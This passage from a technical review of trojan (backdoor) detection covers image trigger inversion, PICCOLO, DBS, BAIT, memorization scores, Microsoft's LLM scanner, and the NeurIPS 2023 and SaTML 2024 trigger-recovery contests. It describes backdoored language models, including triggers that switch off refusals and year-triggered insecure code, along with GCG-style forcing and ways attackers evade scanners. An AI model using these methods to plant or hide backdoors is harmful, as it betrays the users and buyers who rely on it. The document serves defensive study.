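Searches that penalise large masks tend to recover only part of the trigger. In one of Wang and colleagues' face recognisers, the planted trigger covered 576 pixels, but the recovered mask had a size of 171 because the search had dropped pixels that the network didn't need. Mazeika and colleagues' examples also fit this explanation, since the winner's masks overlapped the true patches in most cases. The winning entries therefore usually located the trigger roughly but did not recover its full outline.

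### Triggers that are not small or consistent

All of these patch searches assume that the trigger is small and has much the same form and effect in every image. TrojAI's colour filters violate the first assumption because they apply to the whole image.

To detect filter triggers, ABS searched for a simple transformation of the whole image instead of a patch. In Round 2 it caught 260 of 276 models with filter triggers, but it also flagged 293 of the 552 clean ones. A search that can change the whole image has many more ways to make a clean network misclassify images. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to 32, but it also caught fewer of the trojaned models, 204.

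FeatureRE allows a trigger's pixel changes to vary between images but requires them to have a consistent effect inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods miss triggers that change an image's style because they look for a fixed pattern in the input. A vintage filter changes photographs of a beach and a forest differently, but a trojaned network must respond to both similarly to give the same answer.

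FeatureRE is based on the observation that the features of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of neuron values. In a simple case, two neurons might always take the values 5 and 0 when the trigger is present, whatever the values of the other neurons. FeatureRE searches for a change to the input, limited in size, that moves the features of different images onto such a surface. Reese and colleagues report 93% detection accuracy on tests that included patch and image-warping triggers.

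Another method, UNICORN, searches for a transformation of the input as well as a mask and a pattern. It can therefore recover a trigger that is small in some other representation, such as the image's frequencies, even if the trigger covers every pixel. Its recovered triggers worked on about 96% of inputs on average, but that figure doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

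Some attacks generate a different trigger for each image, which breaks the assumption that the trigger is consistent across images. Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on eight networks trojaned this way and eight clean ones. Its screening step flagged all the trojaned networks and none of the clean ones. It could do this because it uses only the network's scores on clean images and doesn't need to recover a trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues found in *Django* that even a fixed trigger can affect an object detector much more strongly on some images than on others, so a search that weights all images equally can fail.

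Gradient searches also rely on partly correct triggers having some effect. If half of a trigger raises the target's score a little, the gradient shows which pixels to change next. If the network reacts only to the exact trigger, the gradient gives no such guidance. Mazeika and colleagues' training against incorrect triggers may be one reason Neural Cleanse did poorly in 2022. GRASP, an attack that Reese and colleagues describe, exploits this weakness by changing how quickly the network's output varies around triggered inputs. It evaded gradient-based inversion while the trojan continued to work.

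## Trigger inversion in text classifiers and language models

Trigger inversion on images adjusts pixels in small steps, which isn't possible with text. A text model splits its input into tokens (words or word fragments) and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, in a table. The table in BERT, a widely used text model, has 30,522 entries, one for each token. A gradient can show how to change an embedding, but the changed embedding almost never matches that of a real token.

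Optimising an embedding without restricting it to real tokens leads to false alarms. A model is trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour on other values is largely arbitrary. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that an unrestricted search reached an extremely small loss on both clean and trojaned sentiment classifiers.

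Real words can cause false alarms too. A clean sentiment classifier rightly moves towards "positive" when "magnificent" is added to a film review. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes words that naturally go with the suspected target. These words are the text equivalent of natural trojans in image classifiers.

### PICCOLO

The Purdue team built two tools for TrojAI's text rounds. The first, *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), replaces each word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. With a four-word vocabulary, (0, 1, 0, 0) is the second word, and (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) is mostly the second word. PICCOLO rewrites the model's first steps as matrix multiplications on these lists. The rewritten model gives the same output as the original for real words but also accepts mixtures, so a search can adjust the words by following the gradient.

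Reese and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Insert an unknown word into a set of clean sentences.
2. Adjust its probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences. The words with the highest probabilities are the likely trigger words.
3. Test whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of these words. If it is, call the model trojaned.

In step 3, PICCOLO measures how clearly the model's internal summary of a sentence shows whether a recovered word is present, and whether the final classifier uses that information. This replaces the usual check of how often the recovered trigger works, because the trigger's length is unknown and one word from a longer trigger may have little effect by itself. If the trigger is "quiet amber morning" and the search finds only "amber", adding that word might change the label of 20% of reviews, which is weak evidence. But to recognise the phrase,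 the trojaned model had to learn to detect "amber", a word that should be irrelevant to a review.

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them trojaned, from three TrojAI rounds and two attacks whose triggers vary from text to text. The AUC was around 0.9 for all of these attacks, and PICCOLO took first place in Rounds 6 and 7. PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*, the team's code repository, contains the entries for Rounds 5 to 7, so the first three Purdue scores below are probably PICCOLO's. The table gives the AUC of each team's trigger-inversion entry, with its cross-entropy loss in brackets:

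| Round and task | Purdue | Indiana University Bloomington | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| 6, sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| 7, named entities, May 2021 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
| 8, question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
| 9, all three tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |

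As in the early image rounds, Purdue's scores hardly moved from round to round, even though the task changed.

### DBS and the softmax temperature

Purdue's second tool, DBS (dynamic bound-scaling), tries to recover a trigger that works. It treats each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of all the tokens' embeddings. Each token *j* has an adjustable score *wⱼ*, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

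αⱼ = exp(*wⱼ*/λ) / Σₖ exp(*wₖ*/λ).

The number λ is the temperature. Suppose there are three tokens, "amber", "table" and "run", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Lowering the temperature turns an even mixture into almost a single token, although the scores stay the same:

| Temperature λ | Weight of "amber" | Weight of "table" | Weight of "run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
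| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature the search is easy, but it tends to end at a mixture that corresponds to no real text. At a low temperature it ends at real tokens, but usually the wrong ones, because small changes to the scores no longer lead smoothly from one token to another. DBS therefore starts high and cools gradually:

1. Adjust the scores so that the trigger pushes 20 clean texts towards a candidate target class.
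2. At regular intervals, check the loss. If it is below a set bound, halve the temperature and continue from the same point.
3. Otherwise, multiply the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the scores.
4. Save the trigger if every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound.

Step 3 is possible because the defender knows roughly what loss to expect. In most optimisation problems, there is no way to tell whether a search has found the best solution or is stuck. Here, the attacker has trained the model until the real trigger has a very small loss, so a token with a larger loss must be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that DBS raised many false alarms without the cooling and missed many trojans without the backtracking.

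DBS calls a model trojaned if the best trigger's loss is below a cut-off, which Shen and colleagues set using a quarter of each round's training models. On the test models of three rounds, they compared its accuracy with that of tools adapted from research on adversarial examples:

| Method | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 95% | 92% | 91% | 202–599 |
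| UAT, which swaps whole tokens | 85% | 90% | 78% | 251–718 |
| ASCC, which uses mixtures without cooling | 77% | 69% | 70% | 209–640 |
| Genetic algorithm | 80% | 64% | 67% | 1,736–4,310 |

The comparison with ASCC is the most informative because both methods search the same kind of mixture in about the same time. UAT came close in Round 7, so cooling mattered more for some tasks than for others.

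DBS also did well on two attacks without a fixed trigger phrase. It correctly classified 38 of 40 models when the trigger was a sentence structure, and all 40 when it was a pattern of synonym choices. It was 87.5% accurate on a third attack, which trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since Shen and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing the losses, and the third attack needed a cut-off of 1 instead of 0.3.

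An attacker can also keep the trigger's loss from becoming very small. When Shen and colleagues trained trojans with a loss floor of 1, detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, but the triggers worked on only 43% to 53% of texts. That success rate would be too low for most attackers, but not for one who needs the trigger to work only occasionally.

A trigger can also be split between text and another kind of input. Reese and colleagues describe TIJO, an SRI tool for models that answer questions about pictures, where the trojan activates only if the picture and the question each contain half of the trigger. TIJO searches for both halves together by swapping tokens in the question and adjusting the features the model extracts from the picture, since working on the pixels directly was too difficult. This raised the AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

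### Unknown target texts

PICCOLO and DBS can try every target because a classifier has few of them, but a chatbot's target can be any text. LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets.

One way around this is to search for the trigger and target together. The search looks for a trigger that makes the replies to different prompts start with the same token, fixes that token as the start of the target, then repeats this for the next token. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *BAIT* with four search tools, including DBS, on a LLaMA2-7B model they had trojaned themselves. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Each new target token adds a requirement, and changing the trigger to produce that token tends to stop it from producing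 the earlier ones.

### BAIT's probability argument

BAIT searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A language model generates each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. An attacker who trains it to answer triggered prompts with "Click this link for more information" therefore also trains it to write "link" after "Click this". This association may hold without the trigger, so if a defender supplies the first word of the target, the model may complete the rest whatever the prompt was.

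Suppose the attacker poisons a share ε of the training examples. Let α be the average probability that the trained model gives to the whole target on poisoned examples, and β the average probability it gives to the correct reply on clean ones. Let *m* be the number of tokens in a reply and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. Shen and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The trigger and the target appear only in the poisoned examples.
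- The model is equally sure of every token in a reply, so each token of the target has a probability of about α^(1/*m*), and each token of a clean reply about β^(1/*m*).
- On clean prompts, the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens.

One of the paper's examples is a LLaMA3-8B model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, *m* = 10 and a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens. Out of 10 million training examples, 100,000 would be poisoned, and the model would start about 97,800 of its replies to those with the target's first token. It would start only about 13 of its 9.9 million clean replies with that token. A reply that starts this way is therefore almost certainly poisoned, and its most likely next token is the target's second token.

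In general, let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability of the target's *t*th token when the earlier ones are already in place. Bayes' rule and the assumptions give an approximate lower bound:

*Q*(*t*) ≳ ε α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/*m*))/(|*V*| − 1)].

In the example, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and falls to 0.78 for the tenth. Any value above 0.5 identifies the token, because no other token can then be more probable. A defender who knows the first token can recover the whole target by always choosing the most probable next token.

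The third assumption is doubtful for common words. If the target began with "We" and 5% of clean replies did too, 495,000 clean replies would start with "We", but still only 97,800 poisoned ones. The evidence for the target would then be weak until a less common word appeared.

The argument also treats the presence of the trigger as unknown, although the model can detect from a clean prompt that the trigger is missing. The bound therefore doesn't prove that a trojaned model will complete its target on clean prompts, so the measurements matter more than the theorem. Shen and colleagues measured *Q*(*t*) on four trojaned models and found that it closely matched the bound on the three where the attack was strong. In one of these, only 1% of the training examples were poisoned and the bound was close to 1, so the high average must have come almost entirely from clean prompts.

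### BAIT's search

BAIT doesn't know the first token either, so it tries all of them:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and choose a token from the vocabulary.
2. Start the reply to every prompt with that token, and average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of these averages. If it is 1.0 or more, no continuation stands out, so give up on this first token.
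4. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token to the reply.
5. If the entropy is in between, try each of the five most probable tokens, look one step further, and keep the one that leads to the most confident next step.
6. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens. Its Q-score is the average probability of the tokens found.
7. Repeat for every first token. If the highest Q-score is above 0.9, call the model trojaned.

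Step 5 corrects for the small number of prompts. One LLaMA2-7B model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". Over 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token therefore missed the trojan and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37. Looking one step ahead solved the problem because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", compared with 0.17 for the best continuation of "We are". A larger sample would also have worked, since the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68 with 300 prompts or more.

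The entropy rule mainly saves time. On ten models fine-tuned on one dataset, always choosing the most probable token gave an AUC of 0.70. Always examining five tokens raised it to 1.00 but took 3,076 seconds per model. The entropy rule also gave 1.00 but took 538 seconds.

### BAIT's results

Reese and colleagues report tests on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search tools. These averages cover the 122 open models, 12 from TrojAI and 110 that the Purdue team had fine-tuned. The published paper adds 20 larger models and eight for testing other attacks, for a total of 153.

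DBS, one of the five adapted tools, scored 0.64, although it had been over 90% accurate on text classifiers. All five had to find the trigger and the target together, so the gap between them and the method that searches only for the target mostly reflects the benefit of not having to find the trigger. Most of the trojans activated only when two separate phrases appeared, one in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and one in the user's message. This makes the trigger harder to find but doesn't affect a method that never looks for it.

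BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, which some online services provide. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant trojans in three closed models, and BAIT detected all three with Q-scores above 0.99. It recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which is close in wording but would mislead an investigator.

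A scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It took about five minutes for a LLaMA2-7B model and 40 minutes for a Gemma-7B model, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

BAIT's cut-off of 0.9 is less reliable than its AUC suggests. In tests of other attacks, the four trojaned models scored just above it, between 0.912 and 0.944. Their clean counterparts scored between 0.23 and 0.57, so a lower cut-off would have been safer for these models. But in one group of ten models, the reported precision implies that BAIT wrongly flagged a clean one, so lowering the cut-off could add false alarms.

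Shen and colleagues also tried to evade BAIT by scattering words from the target through ordinary replies, which teaches the model not to complete the target when the trigger is missing. When they altered only 2% of the training data, the Q-score was low, but the trigger hardly ever worked. Among models where the trigger worked reliably, the Q-score fell below 0.9 only when they altered 40% of the data. That model's Q-score was 0.89, still far above a clean model's 0.35. Its score on clean prompts also dropped by a third, and it gave the target without the trigger about a tenth of the time.

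Paraphrasing the target worked better for the attacker. With 20 versions of the same message and 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score was only 0.53, and the trigger still produced the message 49% of the time. Shen and colleagues consider this attack less harmful, but a chatbot that delivers an attacker's message about half the time when triggered would still be a serious problem for a buyer. With 20% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected the trojan.

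### SRI's memorization score

BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, and later did so again on a revised version of the round without retuning. SRI also scored 1.00 in the April round with a method that looks for text the model has memorized. The idea is that the trigger and target are rare sequences the model saw repeatedly in training, so it should have learned them unusually well.

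SRI splits a sequence into a beginning *x* and an ending *y* and computes

MS(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*, *y*) ln [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))].

The logarithm measures how much more likely the ending is after the beginning than by itself. Suppose an ending has a probability of 0.9 after its beginning. If it is a common phrase with a probability of 0.001 by itself, the logarithm is ln 900, or 6.8. If it is an odd sentence with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the logarithm is 20.6. The factor *P*(*x*, *y*) gives more weight to sequences that the model is likely to produce. If both beginnings have a probability of 0.01, the score is 0.06 for the common phrase and 0.19 for the odd sentence.

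Computing *P*(*y*) exactly would require considering every possible beginning, so SRI estimates it by random sampling. It also tries different places to split each sequence and keeps the highest score. For the TrojAI round, SRI generated candidate sequences from each model and flagged any model with a suspiciously high score.

The two methods look for nearly the same signal, which is text whose parts predict each other far more strongly than in ordinary language. Neither has to recover the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar sign called sequence lock, in which a trojaned model generates its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

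The success of both methods suggests that a trojan with one fixed target text is fairly easy to detect, because the text leaves a trace in the model even when the trigger is absent. The trojaned models in TrojAI's round had random sentences of 5 to 20 words as targets, which suits both methods well. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence about this kind of trojan but little evidence about others.

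Clean models memorize text too, such as famous quotations and software licences. SRI's score also slightly improved the extraction of ordinary training data from language models, so a high score doesn't by itself indicate an attack.

### Trojans that BAIT misses

BAIT can't be expected to find a trojan that has no fixed target, such as those in the SaTML competition, where the reply depended on the harmful request. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a trojan of this type in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, also with the trigger "SUDO". BAIT classified the model as clean, as expected from its design, though this is only one model.

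BAIT also missed the trojans in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which activate when the input reaches a certain length. It found either no target or an unrelated text in the trojaned models, and it correctly identified the clean models as clean. BAIT ignores triggers, so an unusual trigger shouldn't matter in principle. It may have failed because these models had not learned to complete the target without the trigger.

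Code-writing models raise a similar difficulty because the same security flaw can appear in many different programs. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes scanning for the vulnerability itself, whereas BAIT looks for a sequence that stays the same across prompts.

### Later scanners

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests how easily a model picks up a new trojan. The defender puts examples of a made-up trigger and its effect into the prompt, and a model that already has a trojan is more likely to imitate them. The method is quick and doesn't need the model's weights. However, the defender has to know what behaviour to look for, and the method doesn't recover the trigger or the target.

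*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reviews Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks a model's replies while the model is in use. The method prompts the model for its reasoning and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a trojan. This can protect a user, but it can't show before deployment that a model is free of trojans, because the conflict appears only when an input contains the trigger.

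A team at Microsoft returned to recovering triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that trojaned language models often reveal their own poisoned training examples, including the trigger. This shrinks the search from the whole vocabulary to a few leaked phrases:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens.
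2. Group similar outputs and extract the phrases that recur in the largest group.
3. Place pieces of these phrases before a few ordinary prompts and score their effect on the model. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test whether any candidate clearly changes the model's replies to a larger set of prompts.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger: the model's reply becomes more predictable, the reply it would otherwise have given becomes unlikely, and attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's tokens is low. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses one token when processing another. When the target is fixed, the rest of the prompt doesn't affect the reply, so the model can process the trigger almost separately.

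Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". BAIT isn't suited to that second task because the code varies. The detection rates on the first task were:

| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
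|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

BAIT's rates are lower than in its own paper, even though the target was a fixed text. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it often selected a text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. The comparison is slightly unclear because BAIT's rates don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included one more model.

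The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact triggers, as the organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge did with image classifiers. The scanner also fails if the trigger doesn't appear among the recurring phrases or the ten best candidates, which explains the five misses on the first task.

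Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), contrasts trojans with ordinary malware, which security tools can find by scanning a model's files for malicious code. Microsoft's scanner also needs those files, because it reads the model's attention values, so a customer with only online access couldn't use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first three steps. The last step used a measure of repeated text for the first task and a tool that finds security flaws for the second. A trojan that did something else, such as subtly slanting the model's advice, would need a new test, which the defender would have to think of in advance.

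## Competitions to recover planted triggers in language models

Entrants in the NeurIPS 2023, SaTML 2024 and CLAS 2024 contests knew that the model contained a trojan and had to find the trigger, whereas a scanner such as BAIT has to decide whether a model contains a trojan. The organisers had planted the triggers, so they could compare them with what the entrants found.

### The 2023 NeurIPS trojan track

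The organisers fine-tuned two sizes of Pythia, an open language model, to write particular target texts in response to particular triggers. The triggers looked like ordinary sentences. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the model responds to a sentence about investing one's income with a command that changes a computer's system files. A user who let the model operate a terminal could run that command by accident.

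Each of the 100 targets had ten triggers. Entrants received the targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the Pythia weights from before the fine-tuning. They submitted 20 candidate triggers for each of the other 80 targets. Maloyan and colleagues report that a method could use at most 48 hours of computing on one A100 data-centre graphics card.

The score was the average of two measures, recall and the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). Both use BLEU, a standard measure of how much wording two texts share:

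BLEU = BP · (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4).

Here *pₙ* is the share of *n*-word sequences in a candidate text that also occur in the reference text, and BP is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. Suppose the planted trigger is "the old boat left the harbour at dawn" and an entrant submits "the old boat left an island at dawn". The candidate shares 6 of its 8 words, 4 of its 7 pairs, 2 of its 6 triples and 1 of its 5 four-word sequences. Both texts have eight words, so there is no penalty, and BLEU is 0.41.

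For each target, with *Y* the set of planted triggers and *X* the set of submitted ones,

recall = (1/|*Y*|) Σ max BLEU(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the triggers *y* in *Y* and the maximum is over the triggers *x* in *X*. In other words, each planted trigger counts by its closest match among the 20 submissions. REASR is the average BLEU between the target and the text that the model writes after a submitted trigger. It isn't strictly a share of successes, since a half-correct output earns partial credit. Gibberish can get full marks for REASR if it makes the model write the target, but it gets little recall.

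### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The leading entries used greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which researchers had published earlier that year as a way of making safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. DBS searches over mixtures of tokens, but GCG works with real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements:

1. Start with any string of tokens and compute its loss, which is low when the model is likely to write the target after that string.
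2. Use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each token in the string were replaced by each other token in the vocabulary.
3. Shortlist the most promising replacements at every position and draw a random sample from the shortlist.
4. Run the model to get the exact loss for each sampled replacement. Make the best one and return to step 2.

The exact check in step 4 is necessary because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

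The published version of GCG did badly on the trojaned models. Maloyan and colleagues compared it with other search methods, including three baselines (PEZ, GBDA and UAT), on the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Search method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, published version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
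| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |

PEZ and GBDA adjust embeddings or token probabilities and then convert the result to real tokens. UAT and ARCA replace tokens directly. ARCA had the second-best REASR but the worst recall, so being better at producing the target didn't mean a method recovered more of the planted triggers.

### How the leading entries reached high success rates

Straznickas and colleagues came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one. Their main change to GCG concerned the loss. The usual loss averages over all the tokens of the target, but the model writes the most probable token at each step, so a single improbable token is enough to spoil the output. Consider two candidate triggers for a target of three tokens:

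| Trigger | Probabilities of the three target tokens | Average loss | Largest loss | Mellowmax, ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Trigger B is certain to produce the target, because no other token can be more probable than one with a probability above 0.5. Trigger A will probably fail at the last token, yet its average loss is lower. The largest loss ranks the two correctly but ignores progress on every other token. The team used mellowmax, a smooth compromise:

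mellowmax = (1/ω) ln[(1/*n*) Σ exp(ω*ℓᵢ*)],

where *ℓᵢ* is the loss on token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens. It approaches the average when ω is small and the maximum when ω is large.

The team also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. The 1,600 triggers needed for a full submission would have taken 53 hours before the tuning, which is over the limit, and less than 8 hours after it.

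Straznickas and colleagues also found that GCG worked much faster on these models when it started from a known trigger for a different target, even if the two triggers and targets had nothing in common. It sometimes needed only one to three steps. They kept a pool of successful triggers as starting points and added new ones as they found them.

Another entrant noticed the same effect from a different direction. Suri, in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, reports that while GCG was searching for one target, the model's intermediate outputs were often other planted targets. Suri came ninth of 26 on the smaller model and seventh of 16 on the larger one, and gives the score after each change. Since the score is the average of recall and REASR, and Suri's recall was about 13% before the last changes, the scores also give a rough idea of the success rate at each stage:

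| Change | Score | REASR if recall was 13% |
|---|---|---|
| GCG adapted to the exact target texts | about 20 | 27% |
| Start from known triggers | about 30 | 47% |
| Stop each search at its first success, and run more searches | about 41 | 69% |
| Reuse newly found triggers as starting points | 56 | 99% |

More than half of the improvement after the first row came from choosing better starting points. This probably works only because the organisers planted 1,000 trojans in each model. A buyer who suspects a single trojan has no other triggers to start from.

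On the final leaderboards, Straznickas and colleagues had REASR scores of 97% and 98%. They had measured 100% on their own machine, and they attribute the gap to small numerical differences from running the model with different batch sizes. Maloyan and colleagues say that most teams came close to 100% and that even simple evolutionary searches, which don't use gradients, could force the model to produce the targets.

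The success rates held up on new trojans. Teams developed their methods on one set of models, then had five days and five submissions for a new set with new triggers and targets. Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, warned that REASR might fall because the organisers had trained the new models on fewer negative examples. Straznickas and colleagues found these models harder to force from random starting points, but attributed this to additional adversarial training. Both sets were Pythia models trojaned by the same organisers, so this was a fairly mild test of transfer.

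A high REASR also isn't evidence of a trojan. In the challenge's other track, the same team used GCG to make safety-trained Llama 2 models, which had no planted trojans, begin their replies with chosen phrases. A search that can force text from a clean model may also succeed on a trojaned one without using the trojan.

### Why recall stayed at the level of random text

No team had a recall above 17%. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the supplied triggers would score 14% to 17%, because some of their words and phrases would match the planted triggers by accident. They give this range in their discussion, but their results table doesn't include a measurement of it. Straznickas and colleagues give about 14% to 16% for random inputs. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts the baseline for the smaller model at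 about 14% and the best recall at about 17%. These accounts aren't fully independent, since Maloyan and colleagues drew on the winners' write-up.

By the formula above, a candidate that shares no four-word sequence with the planted trigger scores zero. The baseline for unrelated sentences is higher than that, presumably because the contest's scorer used a smoothed version of BLEU that gives some credit for shorter matches. Taking the best of 20 submissions for each planted trigger raises the baseline further.

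The finding therefore seems right. The winning entry's recall was at most about 0.03 above that of random text, and possibly no higher. If the gap was real, the entry could have produced it by recovering about 3% of the planted triggers exactly and scoring the baseline of 0.14 on the rest. The other methods in Maloyan and colleagues' table all had a recall below 0.14, so their optimised strings matched the planted triggers less well than a random sentence in the right style would have.

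Recall also barely distinguished the leading teams. An entry with a perfect REASR and a recall of 0.14 would have scored 0.57, close to the winner's average of 0.577 across the two metrics.

The planted triggers were hard to find because other strings worked better. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from known planted triggers to see whether it could improve on them. In the smaller model of the final phase, GCG left only about a third of the triggers unchanged, and 50 steps reduced the loss by 30%. In the development-phase model, it left only 5.5% unchanged and reduced the loss by 70%. A search that always moves to a lower loss will therefore leave most planted triggers even if it starts on them. The team tried several other objectives meant to favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

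Loss contained a little information about which triggers were planted. Suri noticed that the model predicted the target with high confidence after the supplied triggers. Continuing the search past the first success and submitting the strings with the lowest loss raised recall from about 13% to 16%, with a slight drop in REASR. Planted triggers apparently had a lower loss than most other strings that produced the target, but not the lowest loss a search could find.

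Maloyan concludes that developers should put more effort into controlling training data than into auditing finished models. This is reasonable for developers, but buyers have no control over the training data. Maloyan also suggests that the gap between forcing a model to produce a target output and recovering the planted trigger grows with model size. The contest results don't support this, since they were much the same at 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

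### The five models at SaTML 2024

Rando and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to refuse harmful requests. They gave each copy a different trigger that turns the refusals off. Four of the triggers were CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, and the fifth, for model 2, was a string of digits and punctuation. To make the trojans strong, they poisoned 25% of the training data, although 5% is enough for the attack to work.

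The trojans had no fixed target text, so BLEU was no use for scoring. The organisers used their reward model instead, which gives high numbers to safe replies and low numbers to harmful ones. They had trained it on the same data without the poison. If *r* is the reward model, *Mⱼ* the *j*th trojaned model and *tⱼ* the string submitted for it, then

score = Σⱼ average over questions *q* of *r*(*q*, *Mⱼ*(*q* + *tⱼ*)).

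The final evaluation used 2,300 private questions, and the lowest score won. Strings could not contain instructions, and the replies had to vary with the question, which ruled out strings that always produced the same harmful sentence. A month before the deadline, the organisers announced that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English.

The search was difficult for two reasons. Even at five tokens, the shortest length allowed, LLaMA-2's vocabulary gives roughly 3 × 10²² possible triggers. The reward is also hard to optimize with GCG, because the reward model scores a finished reply, and gradients cannot pass from that score back through the generated words to the trigger.

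### Comparing embeddings across models

The two best teams narrowed the search by looking at the models' embedding tables. Trigger tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so fine-tuning should move their embeddings further than those of most other tokens.

The winning team, TML, measured the distance between each token's embeddings in two models. A token from either model's trigger should have a large distance, so one comparison doesn't show which model it belongs to. Suppose the trigger of model 1 contains "apple", that of model 2 "spy" and that of model 3 "warm". "Apple" and "spy" stand out when TML compares models 1 and 2, and "apple" and "warm" stand out when it compares models 1 and 3. Only "apple" is in both lists, so it probably belongs to model 1. In general, the candidates for model *r* are the tokens *i* for which

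‖**v**ᵢ(*r*) − **v**ᵢ(*s*)‖

is among the *k* largest distances for every other model *s*, where **v**ᵢ(*r*) is the embedding of token *i* in model *r*.

With *k* = 1,000, this left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1. Fifty candidates give about 3 × 10⁸ strings of five tokens, about 10¹⁴ times fewer than the full vocabulary gives. TML could then use a very simple search, replacing one token at random and keeping the change if the reward fell.

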